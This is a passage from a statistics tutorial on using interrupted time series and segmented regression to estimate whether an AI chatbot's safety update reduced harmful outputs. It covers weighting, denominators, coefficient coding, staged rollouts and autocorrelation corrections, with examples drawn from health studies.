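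If the sample deliberately favours risky conversations, each harmful turn needs a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. For example, a risk score might mark 10,000 of a day's 100,000 turns as risky. The developer grades half of those and finds 15 harmful outputs, then grades a tenth of the other 90,000 and finds one. The 15 each get a weight of two and the one gets a weight of ten, so the estimated total is 40. Ignoring the weights would give 16 in 14,000 graded turns, or 114 per 100,000. Since the weighted total estimates the harmful outputs in the whole day's traffic, N should be all 100,000 turns.

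Weighted totals are noisier than ordinary counts. The day's estimate would be 30 if the low-risk group had no harmful turns and 50 if it had two. The variance of the total is about 160, four times that of a Poisson count with a mean of 40, so the developer should use quasi-Poisson regression even if harmful turns do not come in batches. Sampling 14,000 turns at random would give an even higher variance, about 286.

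Favouring risky turns too strongly removes this advantage. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting posts in proportion to their risk score as well as their views narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score, because a few low-scoring violations received huge weights.

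### When the update changes the number of turns

Using traffic as an offset assumes that the safety update doesn't affect traffic, but the update can change how many turns people send. Some users retry after a refusal, others leave, and a filter may remove requests before the system logs them.

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured how users respond to refusals in two public collections of chat logs. The study compared conversations that began with nearly identical risky prompts, where the same model refused some users and answered others. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Among refused users who wrote again, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% escalated with jailbreak-style tactics. Many people in these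 collections were enthusiasts or testers, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary product.

These reactions usually have little effect on a rate calculated over all turns. Suppose an update causes 3,000 more refusals in 100,000 daily turns without preventing any harm. If every refusal prompts one extra turn, the rate falls from 40 to 38.8. If instead 17% of the refused users leave, and each would have sent ten more turns, the rate rises to about 42. Neither change could be mistaken for a 25% fall.

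The problem is much worse if the developer divides harmful outputs by risky requests alone instead of by all turns. In a hypothetical example, 40 people a day ask for something harmful, and the old model answers each of them on the first try. The updated model refuses four times out of five, but each person asks up to five times, stopping once they get an answer. About 27 people still get one, after roughly 134 requests in total. The share of risky requests that succeed falls by 80%, but the number of harmful outputs falls by only a third. Dividing by all turns gives the correct figure of a third, because 94 extra requests barely change a total of 100,000 turns.

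A narrow denominator can also hide an improvement, as happened in a US hospital system that tried to reduce its use of urinary catheters. *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections* (Wright, Kharasch and colleagues, 2011) reports that infections fell from 28.2 to 23.2 per 10,000 days of patient care. But infections per 1,000 days of catheter use went from 7.79 to 8.28, a difference small enough to be chance. The programme had reduced catheter days as well as infections.

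A filter could raise the harmful-output rate while reducing the number of harmful outputs. If 5,000 risky requests a day produce 40 harmful outputs, the rate is 8 per 1,000. A filter that blocks 2,000 of those requests, including 10 that would have led to harm, leaves 30 harmful outputs among the remaining 3,000 requests, or 10 per 1,000. The rate rises by 25% although harmful outputs have fallen by 25%. The developer can prevent this by logging blocked requests and counting each one as a turn with a harmless response.

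In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) recommend always reporting a ratio's numerator and denominator next to the ratio itself. When Microsoft moved a block of links higher on the MSN home page, clicks rose by 74%, but the number of times users saw the block rose by 200%, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%.

The developer should also run the interrupted time series on the denominator, traffic volume. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026), a study of warnings about child sexual abuse material on the dark web, did a similar check. It tested whether the rate at which users triggered warnings changed when a new campaign began, and found no clear change (odds ratio 0.92, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.13). The interval includes a fall of about a quarter, so the check was not very sensitive. In the invented example, the developer needs to know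 why traffic jumped by 50%. If the number of users grew by half and each user sends as many turns as before, retries are an unlikely explanation.

### Turns, conversations or users

The same model can estimate a rate per conversation or per user if the analyst changes both the count and the offset. Each rate answers a different question:

| Rate | What it measures | What can lower it without safer answers |
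|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per 100,000 turns | How often a response is harmful | More harmless turns, including refused retries |
| Conversations with a harmful output, per 100,000 conversations | How often a conversation leads to harm | Shorter conversations, or users starting new ones after a refusal |
| Users with a harmful output, per 100,000 active users | How widely harm spreads among users | Users sending fewer turns each |

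The harmful-output rate per turn and the share of users who receive harmful outputs can change by very different amounts when a few people account for much of the harm. Suppose one user receives 16 of the day's 40 harmful outputs and 24 others receive one each. An update that prevents only the heavy user's harmful outputs lowers the rate per turn by 40% but the share of users who receive any by 4%. The rate per turn is more relevant if the outputs help someone do damage, and the share of users is more relevant if the main concern is how many people encounter abusive answers.

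A rate per user also requires a different sample. A random 5% of turns will miss most of the harmful outputs a user received, so it cannot show which users received none. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first, then sampling from what each user saw. For harms as rare as these, the developer would need to grade every turn from each sampled user that day.

### Models for proportions

A harmful-output rate is also a proportion, since each graded turn is either harmful or not. Logistic regression models the odds of harm, the number of harmful turns divided by the number of harmless ones. With 40 harmful turns in 100,000, the odds and the rate are almost identical, so logistic and Poisson regression both give a ratio of 0.75. In the vaccine study, a logistic-type model gave 7.4, close to the 7.1 from quasi-Poisson regression.

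The odds ratio and the rate ratio differ substantially when the outcome is common. If an update lowers the share of risky requests that the model answers from 40% to 30%, the rate ratio is 0.75 but the odds ratio is 0.64. Someone who reads the odds ratio as a rate ratio would report a 36% reduction instead of 25%.

Ordinary linear regression can predict proportions below 0% or above 100%, which are impossible. Linden (2026), in *Proportion Outcomes in Interrupted Time Series Analysis*, reanalysed a study of Thika Hospital in Kenya, which introduced a policy on antibiotics for surgery in February 2011. The outcome was the weekly share of patients who received antibiotics in the hour before their operation. It was low for most of the 26 weeks before the policy and close to 100% for the 40 weeks after it. When Linden repeated the original study's linear regression, six fitted values were below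 zero, and the 95% confidence intervals extended below 0% or above 100% at 35 of the 66 points.

Linden then used fractional logistic regression, which keeps the fitted share between 0% and 100%, and still found a large, immediate increase when the policy began. The effect was therefore not an artifact of the linear model, although that model's intervals represented the uncertainty poorly. Another option, beta regression, handles only proportions strictly between 0 and 1. It would fail on a sample of 5,000 turns a day, because about one day in seven before the update would contain no harmful outputs.

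If a developer has complete logs, Poisson-type or logistic regression on the counts is usually better than fractional or beta regression. Both count methods keep the fitted rate above zero and account for how many turns the developer graded each day. Fractional and beta regression are more useful when the developer has only the daily percentages.

### The same volume from different users

An offset corrects for the amount of traffic but not for its type. Suppose the invented developer's 50,000 extra turns came from a new business customer that uses the model to translate invoices, and that these turns produced only 10 harmful outputs per 100,000. The existing users would still receive 40 harmful outputs a day and the new customer would add 5. The combined rate would be 45 in 150,000 turns, or 30 per 100,000, and the regression would estimate a rate ratio of 0.75 even if the update had no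 effect. To detect this, the developer has to break the traffic down by who is using the model and what they ask for.

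## Fitting and reading the segmented regression

A regression with an offset, a trend and an update indicator assumes that the update changes the harmful-output rate by the same percentage on every day after its release. Segmented regression drops this assumption by letting the trend change too:

log E(Y) = log N + b₀ + b₁ × day + b₂ × update + b₃ × days since update

In the invented example, "day" runs from 1 to 120. "Update" is 0 for the first 60 days and 1 from day 61, when the update goes live. "Days since update" is 0 through day 61, then rises by 1 each day, reaching 59 on day 120.

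| Coefficient | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Log of the rate at the start of the study | −7.70, or 45 per 100,000 turns |
| b₁ | Daily trend before the update | −0.002, a fall of 0.2% a day |
| b₂ | Gap between the new line and the old one on the update's first day | −0.288, a rate ratio of 0.75 |
| b₃ | Slope change | 0, because the decline continues at the same pace |

The trend after the update is b₁ + b₃. On any later day, the log of the rate ratio is b₂ + b₃ × days since update, so the effect changes over time unless b₃ is zero.

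### Two ways of counting time

Wagner and colleagues use nearly the same coding, except that they number the first month after the change as 1 instead of 0. Their b₂ therefore measures the gap between the lines one month earlier, which matters only if the slope changes sharply and the intervals are long. In *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, Huntington-Klein simulated monthly unemployment figures with a true jump of 10 percentage points and a steep slope afterwards. The coefficient was 10.7 because it measured the gap a month too early. With daily data and a slope change of 0.5% a day, numbering the first day as 1 would shift the rate ratio by only about 0.5%.

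Another coding causes much larger errors. In their 2016 tutorial, Lopez Bernal and colleagues multiplied the indicator by the time since the start of the study, not the time since the change. For the invented example, their version would be:

log E(Y) = log N + b₀ + b₁ × day + b₂ × update + b₃ × day × update

This equation produces the same two lines, and b₀, b₁ and b₃ keep their meanings. But b₂ is now the gap between the lines on day 0, two months before the update. To find the jump on day 61, the analyst must calculate b₂ + 61 × b₃.

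Suppose the update cuts the rate by 25% at once and also makes it fall by an extra 0.5% a day from then on. With Wagner's coding, b₂ is −0.288. With the other coding, it is −0.288 + 61 × 0.005, or +0.017. An analyst who read +0.017 as the level change would report that the update raised the harmful-output rate by 2% on its first day.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a corrigendum that replaced their equation with one in Wagner's form, but the misreading persisted. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 153 drug-use studies from 2021. Only 60 reported their regression equation, and 15 of those misread the level coefficient in this way. *Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (2026) also uses time since the start of the study while defining b₂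 as the immediate change. This does not affect its simulations, because they test only the slope change, which is the same under both codings.

Even when the slope barely changes, reading the wrong coefficient can hide a real effect, because the gap between the two fitted lines is much less certain at the start of the study than at the change. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025) compared the two codings in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, using coronary admissions in Sicily before and after Italy's smoking ban. When the ban began, the rate dropped by 0.25 per 1,000 people, with a standard error of 0.08. At the start of the study, three years earlier, the gap between the lines was −0.29, with a standard error of 0.22. Someone who mistook the second figure for the level change would conclude that the ban had no clear immediate effect.

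It is safest to ignore the raw coefficient and have the software predict the outcome on a given day with and without the change. *Interrupted Times Series*, a tutorial for the statistics package marginaleffects, does this for a simulated year of daily data. The raw coefficient is −17.6, but the two predictions for day 200 differ by 1,014, close to the 1,020 used in the simulation.

### Choosing the shape of the effect beforehand

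The shape that the analyst expects determines which terms to include:

| Expected effect | A safety update that might cause it | Terms to include |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and lasting | A filter that blocks one category of answer | Update |
| Gradual | A change that makes persistent abusers lose interest | Days since update |
| Delayed | Routing users to a stricter model after ten days of repeated violations | Update, starting ten days later |
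| Temporary | A fix for one jailbreak, which users learn to get around | Update and days since update, with opposite signs |

A wrong choice can badly distort the estimate. If the 25% cut arrived ten days late and the analyst assumed an immediate jump, the regression would show a reduction of only about 11%. The days just after the release most influence the estimated jump, and the cut had not yet arrived on those days. The regression would treat much of the later fall as part of a steeper trend already under way.

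A fading effect causes the opposite error. Suppose the update cuts the rate by 25% on its first day, but the benefit shrinks by about 0.5% a day and is nearly gone after 60 days. A model with only a jump would still show a reduction of about 25%, although the average reduction over those 60 days was 13%.

Trying several shapes and keeping the one that fits best can show an effect where there was none. Lopez Bernal, Soumerai and Gasparrini (2018) give an example in *A Methodological Framework for Model Selection in Interrupted Time Series Studies*. They studied a 2012 reform in England that put family doctors in charge of buying hospital care, and used Wales, where the reform did not apply, as a control series. A standard model with a jump and a slope change found no effect in Wales, and neither did the model they considered most appropriate in advance, which had a slope change after a one-year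 transition. But the model that fitted the Welsh data best showed a highly significant fall in both level and slope.

Of the 153 drug studies in the 2024 survey, 139 included both a jump and a slope change, and only 21 of the 153 explained their choice of model. Including every term by default can also be a problem, because the extra term can make the estimate of the jump less precise when there is little data after the update. With 60 days before the update and only 10 after it, adding a slope change would raise the standard error of the jump from about 0.065 to about 0.096. With 60 days on each side, the standard error would stay at about 0.056.

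Wagner and colleagues started with all the terms in their New Hampshire study, then dropped both slope terms because neither was statistically significant. This cut the standard error of the level change from 0.157 to 0.056, which overstates the precision because the data had not shown that the slopes were exactly zero. The overstatement made no practical difference in their study, where the drop was more than two prescriptions per patient, but it could easily matter for an update that reduces harmful outputs by 10%.

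Some effects begin before the official date. New Hampshire patients filled an average of 6.2 prescriptions in the month before the cap, up from about five, and Wagner and colleagues left that month out of their analysis. A developer that announces a stricter filter in advance might see a similar rise in use before the change takes effect.

### Updates that roll out in stages

Developers often release an update to a small share of traffic first. Suppose the example update reaches 10% of turns on its first day and another 10% each day, until it covers all turns on the tenth. If the analyst treats the first day as the full release, the estimated reduction is about 18% instead of 25%.

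The simplest remedy is to leave out the rollout days and keep the day numbers unchanged. Here, that raises the standard error of the level change from 0.056 to about 0.066. The analyst can also replace the 0 or 1 in the update column with the share of graded turns that came from the new version, such as 0.3 on the third day. Wang and colleagues describe this as a penetration variable. This method uses all 120 days and gives a standard error of about 0.062.

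Entering the share of traffic that has the update is an approximation, because the model works with logarithms. Suppose the update reduces harmful outputs by 25%. When half the traffic has it, the true rate is halfway between the old rate and the new one, or 87.5% of the old rate. The model gives the square root of 0.75, or 86.6%, and the difference hardly matters. But if the update removed 90% of harmful outputs, the true rate at the halfway point would be 55% of the old rate and the model would give 32%, so leaving out the rollout period would be better. Leaving it out is also better if the first users to get the update are unusual, such as employees or paying customers.

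*Optimized segmented regression models for the transition period of intervention effects* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to effects that build up unevenly. It replaces the indicator with the share of the full effect reached so far, which is t / L on day t of an even rollout lasting L days. The researchers tested this on monthly births at five Ethiopian health centers after the government made deliveries free in 2013. They chose the L that fitted best, and the estimated long-term effect depended heavily on that choice. A developer can get L from its deployment records, which show how much traffic had the update each day.

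Outside researchers may not have those records. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI writing tool on Change.org, using Australia, which received the tool later, for comparison. The company had tested the tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. The researchers did not know which users had it or how many, so they excluded those weeks and compared the 65 weeks before the test with the 11 weeks after launch. The style of petitions also fluctuated during the test because the company was experimenting with the tool's prompt, so knowing the share of users who had the tool would not have been enough to account for those weeks.

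A release date can also come long before most people are exposed. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI writing, in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Czuma preregistered the break as 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used text length as the offset. Em-dashes were 1.55 times as frequent in 2023–2025 as in 2021–2022 (95% interval 1.28 to 1.93), which looks like a response to ChatGPT.

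The segmented regression showed no upward jump at the release. The ratio for the level change was 0.76 (0.60 to 0.96), while the yearly growth factor after the release was 1.43 times the earlier one (1.11 to 1.85). The apparent drop in late 2022 is probably an artifact. Em-dashes stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 0.22 in 2025. A single trend line through the three years after the release has to start too low if almost all of the rise comes in the third. The figure for 2023 was also slightly higher than the one for 2022.

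Congressional staff could use ChatGPT from the day it came out, but Czuma suggests many may have waited until later models were good enough for routine work. A new Congress took office in January 2025, so new staff with different writing habits may also be the explanation. Czuma calls the interpretation exploratory, partly because more dashes from the releases' headers remained in the text than the registered plan allowed.

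If an update reaches people only when they install a new version of a phone app, the share of turns it covers may rise for months. The regression should use that share instead of the announcement date. A developer can measure the share directly if its logs record the model version behind each turn.

### Days of the week

If the harmful-output rate follows a weekly cycle, analysts usually add six indicators to the regression, one for each day of the week except a reference day. Each indicator's coefficient estimates how much higher or lower the rate is on that day than on the reference day.

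Leaving out the indicators can create a false effect. Suppose the weekend rate is 20% higher and the developer releases an update on a Monday. The high rates on the two days before the release make the old trend appear to rise. With ten days of data on each side, this alone would produce an apparent reduction of about 8%. With 60 days on each side, the bias shrinks to just over 1%, but the indicators still remove a predictable source of noise.

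Lopez Bernal and colleagues adjusted their smoking-ban study for the time of year with pairs of sine and cosine curves, which changed the rate ratio only from 0.894 to 0.885. The same curves can describe a weekly cycle, but day-of-week indicators are easier to read and can capture a sudden change between Friday and Saturday. Neither method can correct for yearly patterns in a 120-day series. If a school holiday starts in the same week as the update, the developer needs data from an earlier year to tell their effects apart.

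### Fitting the example

The analyst starts with one row per day. These are some of the rows, with the expected counts rounded to whole numbers:

| Day | Graded turns | Harmful outputs | Update | Days since update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 100,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 61 | 150,000 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 150,000 | 42 | 1 | 30 |
| 120 | 150,000 | 40 | 1 | 59 |

The next step is to plot the daily rate, which may reveal a missing day, a sudden spike or a bend in the earlier trend. Suppose the update is a filter, so the developer has written down in advance that it expects an immediate and lasting jump. The main model therefore leaves out b₃. A Poisson regression with log N as the offset gives, on average:

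| Coefficient | Estimate | Standard error | Result with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | −0.0020 | 0.0008 | A fall of 0.20% a day (0.04% to 0.36%) |
| b₂ | −0.288 | 0.056 | A rate ratio of 0.75 (0.67 to 0.84) |

To get the interval for the rate ratio, the analyst calculates the values 1.96 standard errors below and above −0.288, which are −0.398 and −0.178, and exponentiates both. The standard error covers only the random variation in the counts. Overdispersion or autocorrelation would make it larger.

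Each period has about 2,550 harmful outputs, so a simple comparison of the two averages would have a standard error of only 0.028. The regression's standard error is twice as large because the regression also estimates the trend. The simple comparison is more precise, but it estimates the wrong quantity, a rate ratio of 0.67.

The developer can then add b₃, the change in slope, as a planned check. In this example its estimate is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.0016, so the data are compatible with a slope change of about 0.3% a day in either direction. Even a change that small adds up over time, and if the model allows for one, the interval for the rate ratio on the sixtieth day is about 0.60 to 0.93. The study provides good evidence that the filter worked when it was released, but weaker evidence that the benefit was still as large two months later.

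The rate ratio also gives an estimate of how many harmful outputs the update prevented. Without the update, the 60 days would have contained about 3,400 harmful outputs instead of 2,550, a difference of about 850, with an interval of roughly 500 to 1,250.

### How far ahead the old trend can be trusted

Suppose again that the update cuts the rate by 25% at once and also makes it fall by an extra 0.5% a day. Thirty days after the release, the log of the rate ratio is −0.288 + 30 × (−0.005), or −0.438, so the rate ratio is 0.65. Under the old trend, the rate that day would be 37.7 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns. With the update, it is 24.3.

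The standard error is now about 0.075, which gives an interval of 0.56 to 0.75. Most of this uncertainty comes from the counterfactual. If d is the number of days between the middle of the pre-update period and the day of interest, the variance of the predicted log rate is approximately:

(1 / 42.5) × (1 / 60 + d² / 17,995)

Here 42.5 is the average daily count before the update, 60 is the number of days, and 17,995 is the sum of those days' squared distances from their midpoint. Because d is squared, the uncertainty soon becomes very large:

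| Time after the update's first day | Rate predicted by the old trend | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 40 | 37 to 43 |
| 30 days | 37.7 | 33 to 43 |
| 59 days | 35.5 | 29 to 44 |
| 180 days | 27.9 | 17 to 45 |

After six months, the old trend is compatible with either a rate that has more than halved or one that has risen. Even these intervals depend on the assumption that the rate would have kept changing by the same percentage every day. A decline caused by bored troublemakers leaving would probably slow once most had gone.

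The estimated effect can also depend on how much earlier data is included. In the English study, Lopez Bernal, Soumerai and Gasparrini found no effect on specialist outpatient visits when they used all the data from 2007, but a clear increase after the reform when they started from April 2010. They preferred the later start because hospitals might have misclassified some visits before then. Replacing the straight lines with curves didn't settle the question, because a curve with one bend showed an increase and a curve with two bends showed none. A developer should start the series after the last known change in logging or in the product, and explain that choice.

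A study of English ambulance services shows that results can depend heavily on a short earlier period. Eleven services joined a program to improve heart attack and stroke care, and researchers recorded each week how many patients received a full set of recommended treatments. The original analysis fitted a single trend to all the data from January 2010 to February 2012. The odds of full treatment rose by 4% a month for heart attacks and 6% for strokes, and the researchers attributed these increases to the program.

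Taljaard, McKenzie and colleagues (2014), in *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, reanalyzed the data with a break at the end of June 2010. These are the odds ratios, with 95% intervals:

| | Heart attack | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly trend before the program | 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08) | 1.05 (1.00 to 1.10) |
| Level change | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.30) | 0.93 (0.75 to 1.14) |
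| Monthly slope change | 1.04 (0.98 to 1.10) | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.07) |

Stroke care was already improving by about 5% a month before the program, which accounts for most of the 6% in the original analysis. None of the level or slope changes is clearly different from no effect. When the researchers excluded the first 12 weeks of the program as a phase-in period, the level change for heart attacks rose to 1.16 and the slope change fell to 1.02, but both were still uncertain.

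Taljaard and colleagues could not rule out an important benefit for heart attack patients. Over the program's 86 weeks, the odds of full treatment rose 3.2-fold, while the earlier trend predicted a 1.45-fold rise. But that prediction projects six months of data 20 months ahead. If the true earlier trend were at the lower end of its confidence interval, the odds would have fallen by more than half without the program. At the upper end, they would have risen more than fourfold, and the program could have made things worse.

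## Autocorrelation in logs and how to correct for it

The intervals in the worked example assume that each day's deviation from the fitted line is independent of the previous day's, which is rarely true in real logs. A user who spends Monday trying to get abusive answers may return on Tuesday. An election or a terrorist attack can prompt similar risky questions for a week. Once someone posts a working jailbreak on a forum, others copy it until the developer blocks it. An organized campaign of misuse may continue until the developer closes the accounts. All of these produce runs of days above the line, separated by quieter runs below it.

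Autocorrelation in daily logs means that nearby days resemble each other. It does not normally bias the estimated effect of an update, but the series contains less information than the same number of independent days would. For example, ten bad days caused by one jailbreak are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### How much wider the interval should be

The simplest model of autocorrelation is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

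deviation today = r × deviation yesterday + new random error

Here r is the correlation between neighboring days. Days two apart have a correlation of r², days three apart r³, and so on. If the deviations were independent with variance σ², the average of n of them would have a variance of σ² / n. With autocorrelation, each day also shares some of its variation with the days before and after it. In a long series this gives:

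variance of the mean ≈ (σ² / n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ² / n) × (1 + r) / (1 − r)

The standard error grows by the square root of that last factor. For the invented update, with its rate ratio of 0.75, the results are:

| r | Standard error multiplied by | 95% interval for the rate ratio | Independent days that 120 days are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 to 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 1.36 | 0.65 to 0.87 | 65 |
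| 0.6 | 2 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 30 |

The formula is for a mean. The interval for a level change estimated alongside a trend over 120 days needs slightly smaller widening factors, about 1.33 and 1.86. If r were above roughly 0.75, the interval would include 1.

Overdispersion makes this worse because the two corrections multiply. With a dispersion of 4 and an r of 0.3, the interval widens to 0.56 to 1.01, which includes 1, whereas correcting for either problem alone would still leave clear evidence that the update worked.

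### Hourly counts and hidden autocorrelation

Splitting the 120 days into 2,880 hours adds little information, because a jailbreak that circulates for three days would raise 72 neighboring points instead of three. If neighboring hours had a correlation of 0.9, the variance factor would be 1.9 / 0.1, or 19, and the 2,880 hours would carry about as much information as 150 independent hours. Without a correction for this correlation, a linear regression would give an interval less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

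Small counts can hide autocorrelation. A daily count varies partly because the underlying rate drifts and partly by chance. The chance variation is independent from day to day, and it dominates when harmful outputs are few. In the table below, the underlying rate fluctuates by 15% around its trend, and those fluctuations have an autocorrelation of 0.6.

| Harmful outputs per day | Share of variance from the underlying rate | Autocorrelation measured in the counts |
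|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.05 |
| 40 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 90% | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 99% | 0.59 |

A developer that ran a pilot on a small sample, with four harmful outputs a day, would find almost no autocorrelation. If the developer then planned a much larger study on the assumption that days are independent, it would expect far more precision than it could get.

Correcting for the measured autocorrelation can still leave the standard error too small. At 40 harmful outputs a day, an AR(1) model with r = 0.28 implies that a disturbance has almost vanished after three days, but the underlying rate still has a correlation of 0.22 at that lag. Chance variation averages out over two months much faster than this slow drift does. In this example, quasi-Poisson regression multiplies the Poisson standard error by only 1.4, and adding an AR(1) correction brings the factor to 1.85, but the correct factor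 is about 2.1.

Hourly counts combine both problems. Forty harmful outputs a day is fewer than two an hour, so the same 15% fluctuation produces an hourly dispersion of 1.04 and an hourly autocorrelation of about 0.04. Both checks would show no obvious problem, and the developer would report an interval of about 0.67 to 0.84 when the correct one is closer to 0.59 to 0.95. Weekly totals would weaken the autocorrelation but leave only 17 points.

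### Looking for autocorrelation

The analyst first checks the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values. For counts, the analyst divides each residual by the square root of the fitted count, so that busy and quiet days are comparable, and plots the results by date. Long runs on one side of zero suggest autocorrelation. A wave that repeats every seven days usually means the regression lacks day-of-week indicators, and a slow arch means the trend is curved. In either case, the analyst should improve the regression before correcting the standard errors.

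Autocorrelation is much harder to see in a plot of the fitted line. Linden reanalyzed 120 months of opioid prescribing by the US Veterans Health Administration, which had issued a directive on controlled-release oxycodone in July 2003. The original study reported no check for autocorrelation. A linear model and a model with autocorrelated errors gave similar-looking fitted lines, but the second estimated r at 0.26 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.43). By the formula above, that would widen the standard error of a mean by about 31%.

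The autocorrelation function shows the correlation between each day's residual and the residual one day earlier, two days earlier and so on. If there is no autocorrelation in a 120-day series, about 95% of these values should lie within 0.18 of zero. The partial autocorrelation function shows the correlation at each lag after accounting for the shorter lags. An AR(1) process produces autocorrelations that decay steadily as the lag increases, and partial autocorrelations with a single spike at a lag of one day.

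Many analysts use the Durbin-Watson test, which compares neighboring residuals:

DW = sum of (today's residual − yesterday's)² / sum of squared residuals ≈ 2 × (1 − r)

A Durbin-Watson value near 2 means no autocorrelation between neighboring days, and an autocorrelation (r) of 0.3 gives a value of about 1.4. The test often misses autocorrelation. In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) simulated 800 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each, using series of 6 to 100 points and r between 0 and 0.8. With 48 points and an r of 0.2, the test detected autocorrelation in 7% of datasets, wrongly indicated none in 63%, and was inconclusive in the rest. With 24 points, it detected an r of 0.8 in only 26% of datasets.

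The Ljung-Box test covers several lags at once. If r₁ is the residual correlation at one day, r₂ at two days and so on up to m days, the test statistic is:

Q = n × (n + 2) × [r₁² / (n − 1) + r₂² / (n − 2) + … + rₘ² / (n − m)]

If there is no autocorrelation, Q over 12 lags should exceed 21 only about 5% of the time. Linden calculated Q before and after correcting the opioid series for autocorrelation. Before the correction, the linear model's residuals had a Q of 4.93 at one lag, above the threshold of 3.84. Afterward, Q over 12 lags was 15.59, so there was no clear sign of remaining autocorrelation. For the Kenyan hospital series on antibiotics before surgery, Q over 12 lags was only 1.45, and Linden saw no need for a correction.

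Turner and colleagues advise against using a test to decide whether to correct for autocorrelation, because if the test misses it, the analyst will report intervals that are too narrow. They would use the Durbin-Watson test only in series longer than 100 points. The hypothetical developer's series is just long enough, but the developer should still plan to correct for autocorrelation from the start.

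### How the corrections work

Newey-West standard errors leave the estimated effect alone and recalculate its uncertainty. The calculation adds up the products of residuals one day apart, two days apart and so on, up to a limit called the bandwidth, and gives less weight to longer gaps. One common rule sets the bandwidth L for a series of T points at:

L = 4 × (T / 100)^(2/9), rounded down

For 120 days, L is 4, and the weights for gaps of one to four days are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Because of these weights, the method tends to correct too little. If r is 0.6, the variance should grow by a factor of 4, but the weights make it grow by a factor of only 2.6, even if the analyst knows every correlation exactly. The standard error then grows by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

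The method's advantage is that it works with almost any regression, including Poisson regression with an offset. *Impacts of paid sick leave policy adoption on heat-associated emergency department visit*, a 2026 study of two New Jersey municipalities, paired it with a Poisson model after negative binomial models failed to converge. The researchers used a two-month bandwidth for their main results and also tried 1, 3, 4, 8 and 12 months. A developer can likewise choose a main bandwidth in days and try several others.

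Prais-Winsten regression removes the autocorrelation from the data before estimating the effect. The analyst fits an ordinary regression, estimates r from its residuals, and then subtracts r times the previous day's value from each day's value, for the outcome and for every predictor. If the errors follow an AR(1) process, the transformed errors are independent. The first day has no previous value, so the method multiplies it by √(1 − r²). The analyst refits the regression, re-estimates r, and repeats until r stops changing. The method is designed for continuous outcomes, so a developer would apply it to the logarithm of the daily rate. This works at 40 harmful outputs a day but fails when some days have none, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

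All estimates of r tend to be too low in short series because the fitted line absorbs some of the drift. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) reduces this bias by estimating r only from the part of the data that no trend or level change could explain. Analysts can add a Satterthwaite adjustment, which widens the interval further to allow for uncertainty in the standard error.

Autoregressive count models handle the counts directly. Typically, the expected count depends on the trend, the update, the offset, and r times the difference between yesterday's log rate and its fitted value. An unusually high rate on Monday therefore raises Tuesday's expected count somewhat. *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* presents Poisson and negative binomial models of this kind, with programs for calculating how much data a study needs. Beta regression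 with autoregressive errors applies the same idea to the log odds of a daily proportion. Box-Jenkins models allow more complicated error patterns.

### The choice of method changes published results

*Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) examines how much the correction matters in practice, using 190 series from a random sample of 200 public health studies. The researchers read most of the data off published graphs and analyzed each series in six ways: ordinary regression, Newey-West, Prais-Winsten, REML with and without the Satterthwaite adjustment, and an ARIMA model with AR(1) errors.

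Pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 3% to 21% of series for the level change and in 6% to 25% for the slope change. In 20% of series, Newey-West found a significant level change where REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment did not, while the reverse happened in only 1%. An analyst who tried several methods and reported the most favorable one could therefore often turn an unclear result into a significant one.

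The median autocorrelation was 0.20 by REML but only 0.05 by Prais-Winsten and 0.04 by ARIMA. In series of at least 100 points, the three methods nearly agreed, at 0.23 for REML and 0.19 for the other two, which suggests that the low figures came from short series. For almost half of the 230 series originally reviewed, the published study either ignored autocorrelation or was unclear about how it handled it. But the medians are a poor guide to chatbot logs, because only three of the 200 studies used daily data.

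A hospital's attempt to control *C. difficile*, a gut infection, shows what can happen to a single result. The hospital began cleaning rooms with dilute bleach, and the series covers 10 months before the change and 24 months after it. These are the estimated level changes in infections per 1,000 patient-days from Turner and colleagues' simulation paper:

| Method | Level change (95% interval) | P-value |
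|---|---|---|
| Newey-West | −0.44 (−0.71 to −0.17) | 0.002 |
| Ordinary regression | −0.44 (−0.76 to −0.13) | 0.008 |
| Prais-Winsten | −0.42 (−0.75 to −0.09) | 0.014 |
| REML | −0.37 (−0.72 to −0.01) | 0.044 |
| REML with Satterthwaite | −0.37 (−0.82 to 0.09) | 0.095 |

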